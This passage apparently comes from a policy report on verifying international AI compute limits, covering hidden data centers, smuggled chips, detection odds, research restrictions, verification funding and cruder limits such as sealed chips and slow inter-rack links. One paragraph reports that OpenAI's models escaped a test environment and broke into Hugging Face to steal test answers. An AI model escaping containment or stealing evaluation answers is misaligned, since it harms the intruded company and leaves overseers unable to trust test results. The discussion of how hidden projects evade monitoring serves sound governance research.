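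These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who is could have a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Public records are a weak substitute for inspections. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, rankings and other public sources for large AI systems, and estimated that they had found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They did find about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but somebody had chosen to make those runs public, so this result is weak evidence of how well the same methods would detect a secret one.

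Spies, informants and intercepted messages could reveal sites that are too small to recognize from above. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be in use within a year, and IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. These agencies keep secret how much they can already find, so public estimates leave out what may be the most effective method.

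### From hidden chips to training runs

An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The table shows the training capacity of hidden projects of several sizes. Developers seldom publish the size of their largest runs, so the last column compares each project with Colossus 2, the biggest site on Epoch AI's list, as a stand-in for the current frontier.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time Colossus 2 would need for the same year's work |
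|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.9 years | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 months | 2.5 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 29 days | 25 days |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median for smuggling) | 8.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 days | 5 months |
| 3,000,000 | 3.8 × 10^28 | 23 hours | 2 years |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could break the example cap but would be tiny by the standards of leading companies. A cluster of 100,000 would have half as many chips as the original Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues identified as the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. It could do in a year what Colossus 2 can do in less than a month.

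The larger rows assume that somebody has gathered the chips in one place. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, often in orders of a few hundred or a few thousand, and training one model across scattered sites is hard. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. The same essay reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret.

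A project also needs computing power for experiments and failed runs, so its final model would get only part of the yearly total.

### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A estimates that the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and it models what a state could do with the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare.

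Plan A's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. It estimates that China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000.

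In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team wrote that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. The team's best guess is a 10% chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. They see about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team calculated that a state with the missing 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

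These estimates are all partly guesswork, and Plan A says that members of its team had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains. The 1.5% looks cautious compared with Plan A's interval, but less so compared with the evidence from smuggling, where Epoch AI's median is twice as high. A treaty would provide tools that export officials lack, including a compulsory register and inspectors inside China. But a government preparing to cheat could plan the diversion centrally, which might work better than a gray market of small vendors.

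The same percentage also represents more computing power as the world's total grows. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's AI computing power was about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In Plan A's scenario, 1.5% is three million in 2029.

### Combining several chances of detection

Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a particular hidden project, sales records 40% and informants 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore 79%, compared with 50% for satellites alone.

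But detection methods often miss the same projects. Satellite images and electricity records, for example, both become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. If half of all hidden projects use only small sites, and both methods find every large site and no small ones, each method finds 50% of the projects. The formula, which assumes that the methods fail independently, gives 75% for the pair. The true figure is 50%, because both methods find the same projects.

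Repeated searches can also find fewer projects than the yearly discovery rate suggests. If each project has a 20% chance of discovery each year, and the years are independent, it has an 89% chance of being found within ten years. But if half of all projects have a 40% chance each year and the other half have none, the first-year rate is still 20%, yet ten years of searching will find only about half of them. A verifier gains most by adding a method that depends on different evidence, such as sales records, which are just as useful for small buildings as for large ones.

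Inspectors could also visit possible sites at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. In one case, the network performs 10^27 FLOP within two years, which would take about 40,000 H100s. Smaller sites attract less attention, but the violator needs more of them, and discovering one is enough to expose the violation. If the network had four sites among 1,000 buildings that could house them, inspectors would have to visit about 530 buildings. If it had 40 smaller sites among 20,000 possible buildings, they would have to visit about 1,400, less than three times as many, even though there are twenty times as many buildings to choose from.

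The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating is largely a political question, and it depends on how the potential violator sees the stakes. A rational government cheats only if the chance of discovery times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping discovery times the gain. If the gain is G and the penalty is P, any chance of discovery above G/(G + P) deters it. This threshold is 50% when the gain and the penalty are equal. A government that values a secret lead in AI at nine times the penalty will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 90%.

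### Better algorithms make smaller projects dangerous

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point." For finding hidden data centers, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The example cap of 10^26 FLOP is already slightly beyond that point, since 7,900 H100s, which is below the threshold, could exceed the cap in a year.

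Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model, which could bring it down to an amount that escapes detection. Scher and co-authors cited a reduction by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s a year to train today could be trained in the same time with about 10,000 two years from now and 400 five years from now. If the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would take almost six years to reach 10,000.

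Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites. However, they do not recommend that researchers concentrate on the search, because progress may be harder there.

Plan A aims to delay the problem by letting permitted computing power grow while holding back algorithms, because a hidden project can copy published ideas but not chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after release. The AI Futures Project says the discovery could be "a huge gift" to covert projects, and the two presidents eventually agree to ban the technique. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project would learn of such a result at the same time as everyone else, before any ban.

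Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how serious this is. One thought researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small groups would gain little from it. A third asked what secrecy would achieve if the American and Chinese governments both had the algorithm, since either could run it without the other knowing. Restricting publication could keep a dangerous method from other groups, but it would not help the two governments check on each other.

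### Checking restrictions on research

Governments that want a cap to stay enforceable for longer could also restrict research on algorithms, but they would have much less physical evidence for verifying those restrictions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations were developed with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which fits in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

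Inspectors may not need to find all the hidden chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. They might also want to do the final training run in a declared data center, where inspectors could notice the new methods.

Scher lists 28 possible measures: 8 for secret projects, 12 for organizations that have declared themselves, 5 for declared chips, and 3 for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. One model for encouraging whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for an informant's family.

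A rule requiring several employees to sign a statement that their organization is doing no banned research could start without new technology, as could the other measures that rely on people. Short-notice searches have a legal precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members request an inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

A ban would have some effect even where nobody could check compliance, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Nobody knows how much efficiency gains would slow as a result.

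AI systems that can do research would weaken most verification methods that rely on people. A secret project currently needs experts, who are rare and may talk. Once AI can replace them, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than people and with fewer legal objections, but only on chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest part of the problem and is unsure how easy it would be to verify research restrictions.

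### How large a hidden project each limit could tolerate

A cap can still work if any hidden project is too small to exceed it. The table shows how large a project would have to be to exceed the cap if it had a year and used all its computing power on one run. The third column applies if negotiators cut the cap to a third of its level each year to keep up with better algorithms.

| Limit | Hidden H100s needed to break it in a year | The same, three years later | Could satellites and power records find a project this size today? |
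|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 2,900 | Probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 290 | Borderline |
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 29 | Unlikely |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 3 | No |
| Ban on research into algorithms | Fewer than 8 for many experiments | – | No |

Under a limit on capability, the number of hidden chips a verifier can tolerate shrinks over time, as it does under a cap that negotiators keep lowering, because reaching the same capability takes fewer chips. At 10^25 FLOP and below, a verifier would have to rely on tracing chips and on informants. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for. If one state controlled a tenth of them and put them in one place, it could exceed even a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

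Limits that allow permitted AI to keep improving can tolerate far more hidden computing power. Plan A accepts the risk of a hidden project with hundreds of thousands of chips because it expects open projects to stay well ahead. The same project would be much more dangerous during a complete halt, when nobody else is advancing. Suppose the best model at the start of a halt took three months to train on Colossus 2. With only 10,000 hidden H100s, a state would need algorithms about 37 times as efficient to train a matching model in a year. If efficiency kept tripling annually, the state would have those algorithms in a little over three years. If the halt slowed the gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, getting them would take about nine years.

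## Whether money and institutions could shorten the research

A first large increase in funding would probably save years, because so few engineers work on AI verification today. After that, the schedule would depend mostly on negotiations and on rivals inspecting each other's equipment, which governments can't speed up much by spending more.

### Who does the work

Two small companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, are building pilot systems on real hardware, and research institutes do much of the other work. MIRI published Cankaya's design for existing data centers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the report by Harack and colleagues, studies which agreements states could verify. At RAND, Anjay Friedman works on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely, and Mauricio Baker has proposed checks on chips' memory that might avoid retrofitting data centers. Groups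 at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to prove cryptographically how much computing a training run used, which is necessary for verifying a FLOP cap.

Many of these people met in May 2026 at a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Most of the support offered there was for starting projects. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the organizers offered quick research grants, the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for new organizations, and IFP was offering $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help finding a team and funding. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring. The workshop report gives no staff numbers or budgets for any of these groups, and neither does Amodo's description of its own work and Lucid's.

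Tom Milton's estimate of about 15 full-time engineers worldwide is the best guide to the size of the field. If each costs $400,000 a year including equipment, which is only a guess, the engineering costs about $6 million a year, the price of 200 H100s.

Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of this research. A customer may want proof that the model answering its questions is the one that outside experts tested, and a developer may want to detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype of provable inference before it released FlashProve. But there is no market for a device that shows China whether an American company is secretly training a model, so governments or philanthropists will have to pay for that.

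They would also have to decide who is in charge. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls AI verification "an orphaned problem" because influential people have noticed it but have not agreed on the next steps or who should take them. Cankaya's design does not cover hidden data centers, and a reply under an earlier draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, explains that the solutions to that problem look more political than technical. Excluding them is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves the problem to governments, and none has taken responsibility for delivering a system that a rival would accept.

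### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society may therefore need a way to gain time. The statement didn't name an agency, a budget or a deadline.

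A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside and outside the companies.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 gave their names and 267 remained anonymous. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the total at 1,224 the next day and quoted an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. SpaceX,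 which owns xAI, was the only leading developer missing. The same estimate puts the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about 26,000, or 1,750 for every engineer in Milton's count.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Either company could multiply the field's budget without waiting for the government. In June, the OpenAI Foundation had announced more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cyber-resilience, safer models and AI's effect on young people. Verification was not a named category, but it might qualify as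 work on safer models.

The signers agreed on less than readers might infer from their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, complained that the statement played down the danger, and doubted that security measures and oversight could contain AI that improves itself.

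A voluntary arrangement among American labs could rely on auditors, while a treaty with China needs equipment that neither country can secretly control. Some of the money will be wasted until somebody decides which kind of agreement the engineers should build for.

### What Washington has done since

The US government has announced no program to build the tools the signers asked for, though it has been active on AI since July. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework to the public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

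In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. This was progress from the spring, when only China had announced talks. Yet within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

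Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But companies choose their own controls under the accord, as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) explains. The auditors might find real problems, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an auditor hired by an American company.

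The natural place for verification research in the U.S. government would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, or its successor, CAISSI, whose name includes "Super Intelligence". In November the successor had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). The White House had also asked the successor's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such an agency could still fund research, but it would struggle to persuade another country that its technical findings were independent.

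Congress has considered giving the center more money. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. The center would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. It would also license independent auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. None of these duties requires the center to build a network tap or a secure recomputation server, so the money might not speed up verification research.

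The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Many AI safety groups opposed it, and leaders of both parties in the House were skeptical. In July the sponsors introduced one part as the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, transparency and incident reports. The $100 million doesn't appear in the announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before early January. Even if Congress authorized the spending, it would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill.

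### What governments spent on nuclear verification

Amodo names two nuclear programs, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment, as inspirations for AI verification. In both cases a government took responsibility for solving the problem, which no government has done for AI verification.

In 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could police a ban on nuclear tests. Data from American underground tests soon suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. An expert panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research effort, and in 1959 the US government gave the job to ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. ARPA's Project Vela had one branch for detecting underground tests with seismometers and two for detecting explosions in space,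 one from satellites and the other from the ground.

Vela cost tens of millions of dollars a year in the 1960s, or hundreds of millions in today's money. It paid for about 120 standardized seismic stations in some 60 countries and helped turn seismology from a small academic field into a large one. Seismologists learned to distinguish most explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that shakes the interior equally hard. The first Vela satellites reached orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect.

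A well-funded program with a clear owner produced working satellites in four years. The ban on underground tests took much longer. Governments signed a complete test ban only in 1996, and it still isn't in force.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Seismic estimates were disputed, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a formula calibrated in Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The two countries addressed this distrust directly with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August and September 1988 each set off an explosion at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock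 wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened.

The first of these tests happened about eight months after Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the experiment. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it. American laboratories had been developing the cable method since the 1970s, so a shortage of research money doesn't explain most of the delay.

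Scientists can set up monitoring equipment quickly when a host government lets them in. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the Kazakh test site. The first were running within about two months.

Budgets for nuclear verification today mostly pay for operations, such as inspectors' salaries and the upkeep of stations. The table lists these operating costs separately from research spending. The nuclear figures are rounded, and those for existing agencies are from the mid-2020s.

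| Program | Mainly research or operations | Yearly budget in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vela in the 1960s | Research | Hundreds of millions |
| US nuclear nonproliferation research and development | Research, though part of it builds satellite sensors for routine use | $700 million to $800 million |
| IAEA safeguards | Operations | About $180 million |
| Test-ban monitoring organization | Operations, including completion of its network | About $130 million |
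| CAISI under the draft bill | Testing and standards | $100 million |
| AI verification engineers | Research | About $6 million, on the guess of $400,000 each |

If this guess is right, the United States alone spends over a hundred times as much on nuclear nonproliferation research as the world's AI verification engineers would cost. The comparison leaves out policy researchers and company projects such as FlashProve, so the true gap is smaller, but it would still be large if AI verification cost five times as much. The operating budgets also suggest that running an AI inspectorate could cost more each year than developing its tools.

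### What money can and cannot shorten

Money helps most where engineers can work in parallel. At present, a failed prototype can set the whole field back because there may be no second team trying another approach. A larger program could fund several network tap designs at once, along with work on cryptographic proofs, recomputation and memory wipes. If one succeeds, some of the others may become unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which.

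Red teams and test clusters are also good uses of money. Several red teams can attack copies of the same system at once. A test cluster of 1,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $30 million, roughly five times the yearly cost of all the engineers. It would let researchers find out whether power monitors produce a tolerable number of false alarms, which Kimpson could not learn from one chip.

Some of this work has a minimum duration however many people do it. Testing a system throughout a three-month training run takes three months. New engineers need time to learn the field, and few people can attack hardware with the skill of an intelligence agency. On-chip mechanisms are estimated to take 4.5 to 7 years, including 3 years to sell enough new chips. If more money halved the development time, the total would still be 3.75 to 5 years.

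Governments also have to negotiate access, pass laws and persuade each other that the equipment is honest. A larger delegation doesn't necessarily finish sooner.

### When doubling the budget stops helping

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. It sets the finishing date, so speeding up any other step saves no time. The following example uses invented but plausible durations for a system that governments add to existing data centers.

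| Step | Months that shrink as the budget grows | Fixed months |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete prototype | 20 | 3 |
| Attack it and repair it | 12 | 5 |
| Manufacture and install it | 8 | 6 |
| Negotiate claims and access, in parallel with the engineering | 0 | 30 |
| Let the rival's engineers inspect the installed equipment | 0 | 8 |

The engineering steps follow one another and take 40 months of work that shrinks with money, plus 14 fixed months. Inspection can begin only after both the engineering and the negotiations finish. If b is the budget as a multiple of today's, the total time in months is:

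max(14 + 40/b, 30) + 8

| Budget | Engineering | Negotiations | Total | Saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 54 months | 30 months | 62 months | – |
| 2× | 34 months | 30 months | 42 months | 20 months |
| 4× | 24 months | 30 months | 38 months | 4 months |
| 8× | 19 months | 30 months | 38 months | None |

The first doubling of the budget saves 20 months, and the third saves nothing. More money stops helping at two and a half times the original budget, where engineering also takes 30 months. The formula assumes that doubling the budget halves the time the work takes. Real projects usually do worse, so they may need more than two and a half times the budget to reach the same point.

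Past that point, governments have to shorten the other steps. If they start negotiating a year before the engineering begins, only 18 months of talks remain when it starts. The total is then 32 months with the fourfold budget and 27 with the eightfold budget, so extra money saves time again. With the fourfold budget, cutting the final inspection from eight months to three would shorten the total by five months even without earlier talks.

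An AI version of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment could help with the final inspection. The United States and China could each open one small data center, where engineers from both countries would attach their own taps and power probes to the same chips and compare results. Each side would learn what the other's equipment does before having to rely on it. This experiment would need a few racks of servers instead of the two nuclear explosions used in 1988, but getting permission might be no easier.

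These durations are guesses. Negotiations could easily take ten years, in which case the engineering would be finished in time even on the original research budget. A low budget is still risky, because governments can't predict when a crisis might suddenly make them willing to sign. Tools that are ready early can be kept until then, and a few years of research cost very little compared with the data centers the tools would monitor.

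### Whether AI agents could do the engineering

AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, could speed up many of the steps that more money would shorten. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Verification engineers can use the same kinds of agents to write firmware, analyze recordings of power use and design circuits, which matters a great deal in a field with about 15 engineers.

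In the example, agents that made the engineers ten times as productive would have the same effect as ten times the budget. The engineering would take 18 months, but the total would still be 38 months. There is some evidence that other steps hold back AI-assisted work. Transformer summarizes research by Mert Demirer of MIT and others in which programmers using AI created or edited three times as many files but released only 30% more software.

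Agents can also attack systems. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Automated attackers could ease the shortage of expert red teams. But a state that wanted to cheat could use them too, and a tap that withstood the best agents of 2027 might fail against those of 2029. Testing would therefore have to continue after the system was in use.

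One objection is that rivals would still have to vet whatever the agents produce. Chinese engineers have good reason to suspect that firmware written by an American company's model might contain a backdoor the company requested. They might also worry about the model itself after the Hugging Face incident. Agents could even slow vetting by producing far more code for people to read.

Formal proofs partly answer this objection. An agent can write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and each country can check the proof with its own software, so neither has to trust the agent. At the May workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper proofs of this kind could do much to eliminate flaws in software and hardware. FlashProve has already proved its protocol this way. Each country could also use its own agents to examine the other's designs. If that halved the final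 inspection to four months, the total in the example would fall from 38 months to 34, a reduction that a larger engineering budget could not achieve.

A proof about a design doesn't show that a factory built the device correctly, so both countries would still have to take samples apart to check. AI companies have the same agents, and far more people and chips. If agents speed up AI research more than verification research, the tools could arrive sooner but be further behind the models they are supposed to help control.

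## Which limits could start with cruder verification

Governments that don't want to wait for better tools can choose a limit that existing tools can check. The simpler the permitted activity, the less a verifier has to see. An electricity meter can show whether a building's owner is complying with a ban on all computing there, but a rule that allows training runs up to 10^26 FLOP requires the verifier to find out what every large job did.

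The table lists five limits, starting with the one that needs the crudest checks.

| Limit | Sign of a breach | Tools needed at the start | Likely errors | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off under seal | A broken seal, or a sealed site that draws power | Inspectors, seals, electricity meters | Undeclared chips; fake chips under the seals | Very high, because all services from those chips stop |
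| No new large data centers | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Satellites, permits | Small sites; new chips in old buildings | Small at first, then rising as demand grows |
| Slow links between racks | A fast cable, or traffic above the limit | Inspectors, simple devices on cables | Training that needs little communication | Low for text, higher for video |
| Inference only | Any training | Auditors inside companies, billing records, whistleblowers | Training data prepared for later use | No new models, but existing services continue |
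| Ceiling on the share of computing used for capabilities research | Jobs that don't match their labels, or chip time missing from the records | Complete logs, agreed definitions, auditors | Mislabeled research; computing rented elsewhere | Slower progress, but more computing for customers |

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal less extreme than shutting off the chips needs verified accounts of how companies use them. Otherwise a company can do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. A freeze on construction is a partial exception. It doesn't restrict existing chips, so it needs no such accounts, but it also can't stop anyone from training on those chips.

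### Sealed chips and a freeze on construction

To seal a data center, inspectors would count the chips, cut the power and put numbered seals on the racks and switches. Before cutting the power, they could use signed challenges to make sure the chips weren't replicas. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 145 megawatts when running and would draw almost nothing under seal. An owner who switched on 1% of the chips would add about 1.5 megawatts, which even a poor meter would show.

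The drawback of sealing chips is the cost. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which at $30,000 each would be $600 billion of idle equipment. The figure is probably lower because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but customers would also lose the services the chips provide. Sealing makes more sense in an emergency, or for chips a country owns beyond an agreed total. David (in Somerville) thinks better tools would make shutdowns unnecessary, which would make a treaty to pause training cheaper and more likely.

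A freeze on building large data centers would be easier to verify at first, because satellites can see a big site for months before its first chip starts running. The freeze would miss sites below about 10 megawatts, and owners could put more efficient chips into the buildings they already have. Negotiators could prevent much of this by also restricting chip deliveries, but inspectors would then have to track chips as well as buildings.

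It is unclear how much a freeze would slow AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. IFP reports that time horizons for software engineering have been doubling roughly every seven months, so a doubling would take 14 months. But the model assumes that better algorithms depend on more computing power for experiments. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without more chips, and its authors acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. If it is wrong, a freeze could do little to slow the rapid self-improvement that most worries its supporters.

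IFP opposes a ban on data centers because, although it would slow AI research, it would also prevent people from using new AI resources for other problems. That is a fair objection to a long freeze, but a short one would mostly delay capacity that companies have not yet built.

### Slow links between racks

Clymer, an AI safety researcher, spent about a week examining whether governments could slow training without shutting down inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) concludes that today's prototypes would cause almost no delay.

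As in Plan A, inspectors could unplug the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and leave ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes a second. They could then add devices that limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. To check whether text services could work at that speed, Clymer uses Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month. Spread over three million H100-equivalents, with 100 to a rack, this is about 6,000 tokens a second for each rack, or somewhat over 20 kilobytes, which is within the limit. Clymer thinks governments could securely introduce both measures with a year of preparation.

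These measures are easy to inspect, but developers could probably adapt their training to them. Clymer would expect a substantial slowdown only if governments achieved at least one of the following:

- Verifiers account for more than 95% of the computing or memory in the inference servers. They rerun a sample of the declared work, estimate how much capacity it needed, and compare this with what the servers have.
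- They wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, whereas Amodo's first wipe took about 24 hours.
- They rerun outputs accurately enough to limit hidden data to less than 0.01% of the traffic. The prototypes that Clymer considered left room for about 1%, a hundred times as much.

Any one of these would probably delay AI development by at least a year, because developers would have to invent new training methods. Clymer expects the measures to take about a year to introduce. Governments that began work a year before an agreement would therefore have about two years to develop something more robust, such as security functions in the chips. Even then, chips with those functions would take years to spread.

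The estimate of a year applies to today's pace of research. If AI systems could quickly invent new algorithms, the restrictions might still slow them, but Clymer sees no fundamental reason why they would have to. However, Clymer became more optimistic about the tools after discussing them with more people. According to a later note in the article, developing them on short notice is feasible, and some prototypes should appear within a few months. Until someone tests those prototypes, slow links are better used alongside another limit than alone.

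### Inference for customers only

A government could order AI companies to stop training and use all their chips to serve outside customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this as a stopgap and says the United States could impose it with essentially no further preparation. This order is simpler to check than a rule that allows all inference, because auditors can compare the computing work with customers' accounts and bills. It also prevents a company from using thousands of copies of its own model as researchers.

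If the penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify compliance. The AI Futures Project would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also favors broad access, with inspectors who question staff, examine equipment and use AI agents to search company records. It argues that together these simple techniques could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for a government dealing with companies under its own laws, but between the United States and China, politicians would first have to let a rival's inspectors into their leading labs.

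The limit has some gaps. Companies might generate large amounts of training data in advance and use it when the pause ended. An outside firm could also produce data with a company's model and sell it back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Company engineers could still make inference more efficient, and researchers could still think of better algorithms without running anything.

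Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing this research creates a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. Other countries might steal the improvements during the delay, and AI could advance suddenly when training resumed. A pause on training is easier to verify than a broader restriction on research, but a long pause could become riskier to end.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the division of computing between training and inference verifiable today or in the near future. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such broad totals are not enough to prevent covert AI development or use. Both may be right, since a verifier could measure the division correctly and still not know which model was running or what it was doing. A rule that allows only inference suits governments mainly worried about future models, but they need another rule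 if a model already in use is dangerous.

Equipment for verifying a pause may not be reusable for later limits. Amodo notes that some verification tools work for several rules, while others are tied to a single claim. A current sensor like Kimpson's would be little help with a cap. Network taps and secure recomputation would be useful for both a pause and a cap, so they are safer investments for governments that expect to move from one to the other.

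### A ceiling on capabilities research

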